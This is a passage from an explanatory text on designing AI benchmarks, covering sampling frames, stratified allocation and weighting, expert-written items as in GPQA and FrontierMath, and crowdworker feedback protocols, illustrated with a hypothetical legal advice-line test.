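| Sampling method | What the builder does | Used at all | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Takes a dataset that is easy to get | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Targeted | Defines the subject and deliberately picks items within it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Keeps the items in a larger set that meet stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
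| Random | Defines the subject and draws items from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

A convenience sample reflects whatever shaped the original dataset. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a model's score on AIME problems provides little evidence of how well it copes with large numbers.

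Targeted sampling lets the builder control coverage but relies on the builder's judgment about which items are typical. Criterion sampling, which includes adversarial filtering, depends on the quality of its selection rule. Of the four methods, only random sampling justifies applying the standard-error formula to a defined population. With the others, the formula still describes how much the score would vary over more items chosen in the same way, but those items may differ from the population in unmeasured ways.

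The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences, and several of the most ambitious attempts to sample real work come from companies.

### Uneven coverage in existing benchmarks

Builders who skip the specification tend to produce the kinds of items that are easiest to find. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that makes the resulting gaps visible. The tool covers about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites. A user describes a task in ordinary words, a language model writes three sample test questions, and the tool retrieves the benchmark items most similar to them. A language model then removes results that are obviously off topic.

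To look for gaps, they took 20 broad capabilities and wrote six variants of each, such as writing a function in each of six programming languages. A language model judged how many retrieved items were relevant to each variant. The relevant share was 86.7% for Python, 74.1% for C++, 47.8% for Rust, 34.6% for JavaScript, 28.6% for Java and 10.0% for Go. Java is far more widely used than Rust, so the coverage does not match what programmers need. The share varied less for creative writing, from 75.9% for fantasy stories to 51.7% for historical fiction.

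These figures are shares of search results, so the figure for Go does not mean that a tenth of all coding items use Go. The model's relevance judgments are also imperfect. In a separate check, they correlated only weakly or moderately with people's ratings of retrieved items, between 0.15 and 0.50 depending on the kind of query. However, a simple keyword search produced the same pattern of gaps, so the retrieval method is unlikely to have created them.

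Diddee and colleagues also found that the format of a test can matter as much as its topic. Some models that ranked near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked near the bottom when they had to choose the best continuation of a passage on the same subject. A specification should therefore define the format of the items as well as their content.

Other researchers have compared benchmarks with lists of what people do at work. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database describes each occupation's tasks and groups all work into 41 general activities. According to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), 452 public benchmarks together cover 24 of these activities. The other 17, which are physical or managerial, have no public benchmark.

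Even the activities that count as covered may be covered poorly. That analysis matches 21 benchmarks to "assisting and caring for others", but nine of them are versions of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Correctly answering a multiple-choice question about nursing is some evidence of medical knowledge but very little evidence of the ability to care for people.

The result also depends on how finely the categories divide the work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps benchmarks for AI agents onto two classifications of work and finds that the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the subject-area categories and 85.4% of the skill categories. Many of the skill categories apply equally to digital and physical work, which makes them easy to cover. The measure also counts a category as covered whether it has one item or a thousand, so it doesn't measure proportions.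 To get the proportions right, a builder needs a sampling frame (a list or rule that defines the population) and some measure of the size of each part.

### GDPval: sampling from occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) measures how well AI systems do paid professional work. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and in each sector chose about five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o labeled each occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

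They then recruited people who had worked in these occupations for an average of 14 years. Each expert wrote tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or making a set of slides. Each task includes a request, any files needed, and a finished product. Reviewers checked each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. Other experts compare a model's work with the human expert's without being told which is which. When OpenAI released GDPval, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on 47.6% of the 220 tasks.

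The tasks' difficulty came mostly from the work itself. A language model screened each submission to check that the task fitted the occupation, needed a computer and had its files attached. It did not check whether a model could do the task. It also flagged tasks that looked like five minutes' work, which pushed the set towards longer tasks, although the experts had the final say. Experts rated the full set's difficulty at 3.2 out of 5 on average, and half of the tasks took four hours or less. Models won more often on short tasks than on long ones, so the set contains both easier and harder items without any filter based on model failures.

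The frame leaves out manual work and every occupation that is not mainly digital. Within the 44 occupations, it leaves out tasks that depend on private data, specialised company software, unwritten know-how or conversations with other people. Each request supplies nearly all the context, whereas a real employee often has to find out what the job is. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of this by cutting the requests to 42% of their length on average, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the short versions, so its scores on the full requests overstate how well it would perform on vaguer ones.

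Experts also chose which parts of their work to turn into tasks. In the terms of Bean and colleagues' review, GDPval uses criterion sampling for occupations and targeted sampling within them. The 220 published tasks involve 26 of the 41 general work activities in O\*NET but only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 specific tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted. Some gaps were inevitable with so few items, but a random draw from O\*NET's task lists would have stopped experts from favouring the tasks that are easiest to write up.

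Total wages determined which occupations entered the set, but not how many tasks each received. An occupation that employs millions has the same 30 tasks as one that employs far fewer, so the headline figure is an average over occupations rather than over hours worked or wages paid. Anyone could reweight the results by wages, but five tasks per occupation are too few for a stable estimate of performance in any single occupation. If each task were a win or a loss at even odds, the standard error for an occupation would be about 22 percentage points with five tasks and nine with 30.

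Adding occupations does not solve this problem. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) presents 83 more tasks, made by the data company Snorkel AI, that add 36 occupations missing from GDPval, including bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers. This raises the total to 80 occupations, with an average of about two new tasks per added occupation. According to the paper, the new set is not a GDP-weighted sample either.

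### The Remote Labor Index: sampling from a freelance market

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had already completed, rather than newly written tasks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, took their frame from Upwork, an online marketplace that sorts freelance work into 64 categories. They considered O\*NET but found its activities too general to measure breadth. For example, almost any computer task would satisfy "Retrieve information from electronic sources".

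They judged 43 of the 64 categories suitable, advertised a job in each one, and paid freelancers an average of $41 per project for samples of past work. They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers. They rejected more than half in review, for example because a project needed contact with a client or the evaluation software could not display the result. They also added some work from other sources. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project has a brief, input files and the freelancer's finished work. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

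Most of the projects' initial difficulty came from the freelance market. The median project had taken its freelancer 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9, which matches a random sample of Upwork jobs. The mix of work differed, however, because the exclusions removed tutoring, project management, most legal work, back-end programming, and search engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear.

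Mazeika and colleagues dropped the Content Writing category and related ones because AI systems could already complete many of those projects, and so they "would not provide much information". They did not remove individual projects in other categories for this reason, so their rule avoids the build-up of wrong answer keys that comes from keeping only the individual items that models fail. But it repeats the problem Bowman and Dahl described, because it removes a skill that models have largely mastered.

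Such a rule can greatly lower a score. Suppose the excluded writing categories made up 10% of the market and AI systems could complete 60% of those projects. A system that succeeded on 2.5% of everything else would complete 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 60% = 8.3% of the market, more than three times its score on the index. The 10% and 60% are invented, but excluding work that is easier for AI always lowers the score. Keeping a few writing projects and weighting them by their share of the market would have preserved the claim about remote work with little extra work.

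In *OCCUBENCH*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) devised 100 occupational scenarios, such as triaging emergency patients or processing customs declarations, and used a language model to simulate the software a worker would operate. They generated tasks at several levels of difficulty, discarded those that AI agents always or never solved, and kept each remaining task only at the level with the lowest success rate. GPT-5.2 scored 79.6%, but this does not show what share of such work it could handle, because the benchmark omits the easier versions of every task.

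A frame can also consist of whoever agrees to take part. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes its 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their main business. That makes the tasks realistic, but the companies do not represent any larger group. Scores ranged from 62.0 out of 100 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources, so a different set of companies could have produced a very different average.

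### Dividing 300 items among three subjects

The advice line has a better frame than any of these, because its log records every call. Suppose that 60% of the calls concern housing, 30% employment and 10% immigration. Each subject is a stratum, a part of the population that the association can sample separately. Suppose also that system A correctly answers 95% of the housing questions, 70% of the employment questions and 30% of the immigration questions. Its accuracy over all calls is

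0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 81%

The association can afford 300 items. If it takes 100 from each subject and reports the plain average, system A scores 65%. That would be the system's accuracy if the three subjects were equally common, but it is 16 points below its actual accuracy on this advice line.

Choosing by the plain average can also pick out the wrong system. If system B scores 85%, 70% and 60% on the three subjects, its plain average is 71.7%, well above A's. But B would be right on 78% of the actual calls, compared with 81% for A.

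The association can get the population figure in two ways. With proportional allocation, it draws 180 housing, 90 employment and 30 immigration items, so the test has the same mix as the calls and the plain average is correct. Alternatively, it keeps 100 items per subject, multiplies each subject's accuracy by that subject's share of the calls, and adds the results. This is the same as counting each housing item 1.8 times, each employment item 0.9 times and each immigration item 0.3 times.

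Both methods estimate the same 81%, but with different precision. Let W be a stratum's share of the population, p the system's accuracy in it, and n the number of items drawn from it. The standard error of the overall score is

SE = √( sum over strata of W² × p(1 − p) / n )

With proportional allocation, the three terms under the root are 0.000095, 0.000210 and 0.000070, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points. Drawing 300 items at random from all the calls, without fixing the number per subject, would give about 2.3 points. Stratifying reduces the error because it fixes the share of easy housing questions, which would otherwise vary by chance.

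The table compares four ways to divide the items. All of them reweight the results by subject where necessary.

| Allocation | Housing | Employment | Immigration | Standard error, overall | Standard error, immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 180 | 90 | 30 | 1.9 points | 8.4 points |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.95 points | 4.6 points |
| Most precise overall | 125 | 131 | 44 | 1.8 points | 6.9 points |
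| Mostly immigration | 30 | 30 | 240 | 3.5 points | 3.0 points |

Moving from proportional to equal allocation nearly halves the error for immigration and barely reduces overall precision. The housing questions are so easy for system A that its results on them vary little, so 100 are nearly as informative as 180. The most precise allocation gives each subject items in proportion to W × √(p(1 − p)), but it improves precision very little, and the association would have to guess each accuracy before running the test. Taking 240 items from immigration would be too many, because the overall score would then rely on only 30 housing questions to represent 60% of the calls.

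### Getting enough hard items without filtering

Sampling at natural frequencies often produces too few hard items, because most real requests are routine. Under proportional allocation, 180 of the 300 items are housing questions, which system A nearly always gets right, and only 30 are immigration questions, which it usually gets wrong. Suppose that system C answers 45% of the immigration questions correctly, 15 points more than A. With 30 items, the gap is about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 100 items, it is about 2.2 standard errors, which is conventionally significant. A rarer subject that made up 1% of the calls would get only three of the 300 items.

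Oversampling means drawing more items from a stratum than its share of the population. Like adversarial filtering, it fills the test with harder questions, but the builder selects them by something known before any model has answered, such as their subject. The association could also use a sign of difficulty from its own log, such as whether the adviser passed the call to a specialist. This selection does not penalise any particular model or favour items because a model disagreed with the answer key. Questions that specialists find hard may still have more wrong keys than routine ones, so they need careful checking. Easy calls stay in the test in smaller numbers, with weights that restore their influence on the score.

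The weights have to be right. If a change in the law raised immigration to 20% of the calls and reduced housing to 50%, system A's accuracy would fall from 81% to 74.5% without any change in the system. The association could keep the three subject scores and update only the weights, as long as the questions within each subject stayed similar. Weighting is more difficult for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because reliable figures for the size of each kind of work are harder to find than entries in a call log, and their exclusions leave parts of the population with no items to weight.

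Reweighting makes the score representative again, which also shrinks the differences between systems that oversampling revealed. If A and C perform equally well on housing and employment, C's 15-point lead on immigration puts it only 1.5 points ahead overall, about half the standard error of that gap. The association should report the immigration score separately when it compares the two systems, and use the weighted total to estimate how many callers would get the right answer.

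## Having experts write the items

The advice line can oversample hard questions because its callers have already asked them. But nobody keeps a log of graduate-level chemistry problems with agreed answers, and questions copied from textbooks may already be in a model's training data. Builders who need such items usually pay specialists to write new ones. The specialists then work from the specification, which lists the number of items per subject, the form of the answers and the exclusions.

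### Building GPQA

David Rein and colleagues at New York University built GPQA in 2023. They needed people who held or were studying for PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry. Recruiting them was a major obstacle, because the people with the most expertise usually have good jobs and do not want extra work.

Each writer drafted four-option questions in their own field. A question had to have one objectively correct answer, and people from other fields had to find it hard even with a search engine. To check that the answer was objective, a second specialist in the same field answered the question without seeing the key and commented on it. The writer then revised the question once, and a third specialist answered the new version. To check the difficulty, three skilled non-experts, all PhD candidates in other fields, tried the question with unrestricted access to the web.

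The team paid almost $100 an hour on average and gave the non-experts large bonuses for correct answers. Without a bonus, a non-expert might give up after five minutes and make an easy question look hard. The non-experts spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. A writer who earns more whenever non-experts fail has a reason to write obscure questions, so any such bonus should also require the second expert to answer correctly.

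The bar association could copy the procedure by having one housing lawyer write an item, two others answer it in turn, and three tax lawyers then try it with web access. If the tax lawyers answer it correctly, the item tests general legal skill or careful reading more than knowledge of housing law.

Across all the questions the team collected, experts chose the answer marked correct 65% of the time and non-experts 34%, where guessing would give 25%. The 35% of cases where experts disagreed with the key don't necessarily reflect faulty questions, because specialists in the same field know different things and make mistakes. In a quarter of these cases, the expert explicitly described making a mistake. Counting those as agreement raises the expert figure to about 74% (65 + 0.25 × 35).

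The 546 questions collected form GPQA's extended set. Filtering left 448 in the main set and 198 in Diamond. For a question to enter Diamond, most of the non-experts had to answer it incorrectly and both experts had to answer it correctly, though one correct expert answer was enough if the other expert had made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

This is also a filter based on failure, but it requires experts to succeed, which makes the answer key much more accurate. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 items had wrong keys. Suppose an expert gives the keyed answer on 80% of the sound items and 20% of the faulty ones. If the builder keeps only items on which two experts independently match the key, 608 sound items and 2 faulty ones remain, so the error rate falls from 5% to 0.3%. Keeping only the items that an adversary model with 90% accuracy failed raised it to 34%. The expert filter also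 discards 342 sound items, many of them presumably the hardest. The calculation assumes that the experts err independently, which is false if they learned the same misconception.

The non-expert trial can distort coverage. Suppose the association commissions 180 housing, 90 employment and 30 immigration items, and drops those that most non-experts can answer with the web. If it keeps 30% of the housing items, half of the employment items and 80% of the immigration items, it ends up with 54, 45 and 24, and housing falls from 60% of the test to 44%. Weighting would restore the proportions, but the test would still lack the housing questions that callers ask and anyone can look up. The association would do better to keep every sound item and record the non-experts' results as a difficulty label. GPQA avoids this problem because it isn't presented as representative of the questions that scientists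 ask.

Filtering also makes the human scores a poor baseline. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports accuracy on Diamond as 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, but those figures are for all the questions the GPQA team collected. Diamond includes only questions that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly, and it excludes every question that both experts missed. A fair comparison with models would need experts who took no part in the selection.

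GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the test came out, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored about 50%, o1 73% and o3 84%, according to Vals AI's archived leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra now leads Artificial Analysis' ranking with 96.3%. People decided which questions were hard enough for GPQA, and their judgment kept the test useful for a little over two years.

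### Commissioning FrontierMath

A system that knows nothing still scores about 25% on GPQA. If a system can solve a share a of the items and guesses the rest with a chance g of being right, its expected score is

score = a + (1 − a)g

With a = 50%, that is 62.5% on a four-option test. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, brings g close to zero. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) sets out the rules for the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer could check, such as a large integer or a matrix. The chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics had to be below 1%. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity, difficulty and shortcuts.

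When answers are hard to guess, researchers can also learn from repeated attempts. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Lucky guesses could hardly have produced the second figure. On a four-option multiple-choice test, by contrast, someone guessing at random 32 times would answer about 99.99% of the questions correctly at least once.

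The rule confines the test to mathematics that ends in a checkable answer, while mathematicians mostly write proofs. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay from early 2025 by a former olympiad medallist, describes how much this can matter. OpenAI had reported that o3-mini, using Python, solved 32% of FrontierMath. The essayist could not get the public version to solve any recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which asks for proofs. Part of the gap came from OpenAI giving the model far more time to reason than the public version had. But the essayist had also helped select problems for contests with numerical answers and had found it surprisingly hard to make them creative. A FrontierMath contributor replied that the problems vary greatly in how easy they are to guess. This contributor had treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint,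 while another had not fully taken it in. A reviewer therefore needs to enforce the rules in the instructions on every item.

OpenAI paid for the work, commissioning 300 problems that it now owns, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The company can see all the statements and solutions except the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Many contributors did not know this at the time, and Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access in advance. A small check suggests that the access did not help OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier in at least one of two runs. It solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI could not see and three of the 28 that it could.

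Besiroglu and colleagues say that mathematicians reviewed the problems in Epoch AI's original set, and they describe no step that selected problems because a model failed them. They tested six models on the benchmark, and none solved more than 2% of it. For Tier 4, by contrast, Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports a reward of $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Thirty mathematicians spent a weekend in 2025 trying to defeat the model and found ten such problems. In its invitation to the meeting, Epoch AI asked them to produce versions "resistant to current AI problem-solving strategies", and the judges awarded their prize partly on the basis of which problems they expected to resist AI longest.

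Tier 4 is therefore partly adversarial against o4-mini, so o4-mini's score on it is not comparable with other models' scores. The screening also did not keep the tier hard for long. GPT-5 Pro held the record with 13% in October 2025, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated less than a year later. GPQA, which used no such reward, lasted longer, although it also came out when models were improving more slowly.

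### Grading difficulty by human effort

Builders who do not want a model to decide what counts as hard can define difficulty by the level of training a solver needs. FrontierMath's lower tiers work this way. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that in the February 2025 version, 20% of the problems were at about undergraduate level, 40% at graduate level and 40% at research level.

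A competition that Epoch AI held at MIT shows the limits of these labels. Eight teams of strong undergraduates and subject experts had 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 problems. The teams averaged 19%, and o4-mini scored 22%. Because 16 of the problems were at research level, Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full benchmark's mix of tiers. This raised o4-mini's score to about 37%, though it had scored only 19% on the full benchmark. Such reweighting works only when the problems from each tier are representative of it, and Epoch AI suspects that those from the easier tiers were unusually easy. There were only seven of these, carrying 60% of the weight, so luck could also have had a large effect.

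Judging difficulty by the training a question requires also conflates knowledge with reasoning. A question may take a doctorate to understand but only one line to answer. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that GPQA's questions measure retrieval of information beyond what a search engine can do, although many people present it as a test of reasoning. FrontierMath has had a similar problem. In OpenAI's tests, o3-mini solved 28% of the research-level problems, only slightly below the 32% it solved overall. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* interprets this as a sign that some research-level problems needed few ideas. In Epoch AI's own tests, however, o3-mini did much better on the undergraduate tier than on the other two, and the lower tiers also had higher solve rates when Epoch AI pooled the results of many models in October 2025. The tier labels seem to rank large groups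 of problems correctly, but they are a poor guide to the difficulty of any one problem.

Difficulty can also be measured by the hours of human work an item takes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which covers the version that followed the correction of errors in 42% of problems, puts a typical problem at several hours for a researcher in the relevant branch and the hardest at several days. A team at MIT that worked through these problems together had less than twelve minutes for each, so it would have failed many for lack of time alone. Measuring hours also includes time people spend on work that is trivial for a computer. For example, a lawyer may need an afternoon to compare forty leases that a model can read in a minute. Builders tend to rely on estimates, since few specialists will spend three days on a problem just to time it. For shorter items, they can record how long the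 second expert took.

Dataset builders can instead ask writers for items that need a given number of reasoning steps. Epoch AI uses a crude model in which a system gets each step right with probability p and solves a k-step problem with probability pᵏ.

| Chance of getting a step right | 1 step | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 82% |

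Two systems that differ by 5 points on single steps can differ by 25 points on ten-step items, so long items separate systems well. Long items also become easy quickly as systems improve. A system that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy per step goes from failing most 20-step items to solving most of them.

The model assumes that steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and that a system never corrects itself. Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician on FrontierMath, disputed the last assumption in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, saying that o3-mini often caught its own mistakes when it had longer to reason. A system may also find a shorter route than the writer intended. For example, an item in the legal test might be meant to require four rules in sequence, but if only one of its four options mentions a court with jurisdiction, a system can answer it in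 one step.

Any scale based on human effort can fail because people and models find different things hard. Mathematics competitions have two well-developed scales, which Epoch AI has used to analyse AI results. The teaching company Art of Problem Solving rates problems from many contests out of ten, and Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team, maintains a finer scale for the hardest ones. Yet *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a Hungarian contest problem about a grasshopper jumping along the number line. Five pupils in the eighth and ninth grades solved it, and a FrontierMath contributor called it easy and standard. o3-mini got it wrong on every attempt, though several models reached gold-medal standard at the IMO later that year.

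So a builder cannot know from human effort alone whether a test will be hard for models, but a small pilot can show this. The association could run several systems on 30 draft items and, if they answer nearly all of them correctly, ask its writers for longer chains of rules in every subject. This would not be adversarial collection, because the association would not drop individual items for having been solved by a system.

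### Whether experts write about what they already study

Bowman and Dahl worried that researchers who test their own field's systems will favour what they already study, yet Bowman co-authored GPQA two years later. The two positions are largely compatible, because GPQA's writers were scientists writing about science, not language researchers writing about the weaknesses of language models. Having different people build the systems and write the test removes the conflict of interest.

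Specialists may still write about their own specialities. Epoch AI asked everyone at the Tier 4 meeting to prepare a problem that tested a technique from their own research, so the guest list largely determined the subjects. Location can also affect what gets covered. Most participants in the MIT competition came from the Boston area, where experts in mathematical analysis are scarce, so Epoch AI chose its advanced problems from four other fields.

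One reply to the objection is to have outsiders write the specification. Bowman and Dahl thought this worth pursuing but doubted that suitable lists of skills existed for most language tasks, or that they would be thorough enough to turn directly into datasets. There is less reason for this doubt when an outside record already divides up the subject, as the advice line's call log does. For "legal reasoning" in general, the association would have to invent the divisions, and its lawyers' interests could shape them.

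The other reply is to use many writers, but this helps only with gaps that arise by chance. Suppose 10% of lawyers specialise in immigration and each writer covers only their own speciality. If the association recruits ten lawyers at random, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them writes about immigration. With 60 lawyers, the chance is about 0.2%. But if immigration lawyers are often too busy to take part and make up only 2% of the volunteers, recruiting more volunteers will bring immigration's share of the test closer to 2%, regardless of its share of calls. A quota for each subject solves this if the association pays enough to fill it.

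*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combines both replies. Its questions cover ten areas of law and come from workshops, a legal team and individual students. Each question then went to a specialist, who could edit it, ask for changes or archive it, before a committee made the final decision. Only three specialists covered the ten areas, and most areas had just one. That probably makes the questions more consistent, but one specialist's idea of a good question could narrow the range of questions in an area that many people had written for. A builder could detect this by comparing the mix of topics before and after review.

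### The cost per item

GPQA cost about $120,000, not counting the salary of the researcher who ran it. That is about $220 for each of the 546 questions, or $606 for each of the 198 in the Diamond subset. A rough time budget for each question is 30 minutes to write it, 15 minutes for each of the two expert checks and 20 minutes for each of the three non-expert trials, or two hours in total.

Two hours per question does not seem excessive given more recent figures. For *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), 17 people with at least a master's degree spent 945 hours on screening, revision and quality checks. They kept 449 questions, each with a solution whose reasoning a person had verified. That is 2.1 hours per question, not counting the time spent writing the originals.

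*MRMR* (2025), a test of how well systems find relevant documents and images, was far cheaper. Each question took ten minutes to annotate and four to validate, which comes to about $1.63 at the base rate of $7 an hour. The annotators had much less to do than GPQA's writers because they were given an existing question, its answer and an AI-generated explanation, and judged whether the answer was right. They knew the explanation might be wrong, but it could still have swayed them.

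The main cost of Epoch AI's set of open problems is paying mathematicians, who must formulate each unsolved problem and write a program that can recognise a correct solution.

Most of these costs come from asking scarce experts to do every part of the work. Having experts only critique drafts takes a small fraction of the time and money needed to have them write the answers, according to *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026).

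## Guiding crowdworkers and language models with expert judgment

An expert may improve a test more by guiding other writers than by writing items. For example, telling a writer that their wrong options are too easy to rule out may improve every item that writer produces afterwards. Bowman and Dahl put most of their hope in this approach, and Bowman then co-wrote two controlled studies of it, both published in 2021. The writers in those studies were crowdworkers, and the models tested are now obsolete. Many builders today have language models draft the items instead, but they still have to decide whether their experts should write items or guide the drafting.

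### Training writers with expert feedback

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) compared four ways of having crowdworkers write reading-comprehension questions. They randomly assigned each worker, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to one of the four. Every worker read passages and wrote two questions about each, with four answer options per question. One group did only this, while another also explained in one to three sentences what reasoning each question required and what made it hard.

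In the expert-feedback group, workers took a tutorial, and the best 60% went on to three short rounds of question writing. After each round, three researchers graded at least four questions per worker. They judged whether each question had one clear answer, how closely someone had to read the passage to answer it, how creative the question was, and whether the wrong options were tempting. They sent feedback to the top 80% and invited them back. About a fifth of those who finished the tutorial reached the final round, which supplied the dataset. The crowd-feedback group followed nearly the same steps, but after the first round its best workers took over the grading.

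Each group produced about 1,500 questions. Ten other workers answered a sample of 500 from each group, which helped separate hard questions from ambiguous ones. The table shows how far two models trailed people on the questions with unanimous answers.

| Protocol | Checked questions with unanimous answers | Gap for RoBERTa | Gap for UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 71% | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
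| Written explanations | 65% | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Crowd feedback | 59% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Expert feedback | 58% | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap between human and model accuracy for both models on questions where people's answers were unanimous. The evidence is stronger for RoBERTa, whose accuracy fell from 92.1% to 85.4%, about 2.6 standard errors. UnifiedQA, the better model, fell from 96.2% to 92.5%, just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance. On all the checked questions, UnifiedQA's gap was 3.3 points without feedback and 3.0 with it, because people also made more mistakes on the expert group's questions. Anyone who copies this protocol should therefore pay for several answers per question and expect to set many questions aside.

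Written explanations didn't help, probably because workers put little effort into them. In a sample of 100, about half were duplicates or near-duplicates, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". Workers weren't paid for good explanations or removed for bad ones, so explanations might still help under stricter rules.

Crowd grading failed for a different reason. The crowd graders agreed with each other less than the researchers did, scoring 0.33 out of 1 after correcting for chance, compared with 0.65. The crowd group's questions gained most in difficulty between the first and second rounds, the only time researchers did the grading. Crowd grading also cost the most, at $5 per question, compared with $3.76 for the expert protocol ($4.23 including the researchers' time) and $1.75 for writing alone.

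Most of the expert protocol's extra cost is one-time training, which came to about $3,900 in this trial. If the same writers could produce 5,000 questions, the price would fall to about $2.53 per question. The trial can't show how much of the training money needs to go on feedback, because the protocol both taught the workers and dismissed most of them. If the benefit came from dismissing workers, a builder could grade a few samples, keep the best writers and skip the feedback.

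### Changing the instructions between rounds

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, had experts revise the instructions rather than correct individual writers. The task was natural language inference, as in SNLI, and three groups of workers each wrote 3,500 items a week for five weeks. A baseline group worked without linguists, a second followed the revised instructions, and a third could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom. After each round, five linguists looked for words and habits that gave away the answer. They banned some words, such as "never" in contradictions, and offered 5 to 10 cents extra for optional challenges, such as writing a sentence that shares no nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs with the premise. Unlike ANLI's builders, the researchers never rejected an item because a model had solved it.

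Models scored about five points lower on the linguist-guided items than on the baseline items. Some of that gap may come from label noise, since checkers confirmed 89.8% of the guided labels and 93.7% of the baseline ones, although the test included only items with a majority label. A model that saw only the hypothesis also predicted the labels less accurately on the guided items. The chatroom made no measurable difference, and it nearly doubled the linguists' workload, which was already 10 to 12 hours a week. With the linguists' time valued at $40 an hour, an item cost 38 cents in the baseline group, about 50 cents with linguists and 60 cents with the chatroom.

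Models trained on the guided data did no better on MNLI or ANLI than models trained on the baseline data. This is less of a problem for test builders, who need items that are hard and correct, than for people who want training data. But it leaves open whether the guided items test language understanding more broadly or merely lack the habits that the linguists noticed.

For *OCNLI*, an earlier Chinese dataset, Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) had 145 language students write natural language inference items. The researchers first asked for one hypothesis per label, then for three, hoping the second and third would be less obvious. The students often produced contradictions by adding a word such as "no", so the researchers told the next writers that they wanted varied inferences and contradictions without negation, and promised a bonus to those who delivered them.

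RoBERTa scored 77.3% on the items written without the bonus and 71.3% on those written with it. Checkers confirmed the writer's label for 89.6% of items in both sets, though they were unanimous less often on the items written with the bonus. The comparison wasn't randomised, because the researchers devised the bonus after seeing the earlier results.

In a stricter version, only one contradiction in three could contain a negation, and violations reduced the writer's pay. RoBERTa scored 70.8%, about the same as with the bonus. Negation no longer predicted the label, but the word "only" now did. On the final test set, a model given only the hypothesis still scored 65%, whereas always choosing the most common label would have scored 38%. A rule removes the pattern it targets, but writers may adopt another, so experts have to check the data again after every change, as Parrish and colleagues did.

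### Editing finished items

Experts can also repair a crowdsourced test after crowdworkers have finished writing it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that a dataset's builders slightly edit some of its test items so that the correct answer changes. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

One item in the bar association's legal test concerns a tenant who stops paying rent because the heating has failed. A lawyer could add that the tenant never told the landlord about the heating, which might reverse the ruling, and leave the four options unchanged. If the added fact reverses the ruling, a system that always picks the longest option would get at least one version wrong, because it would give the same answer to both.

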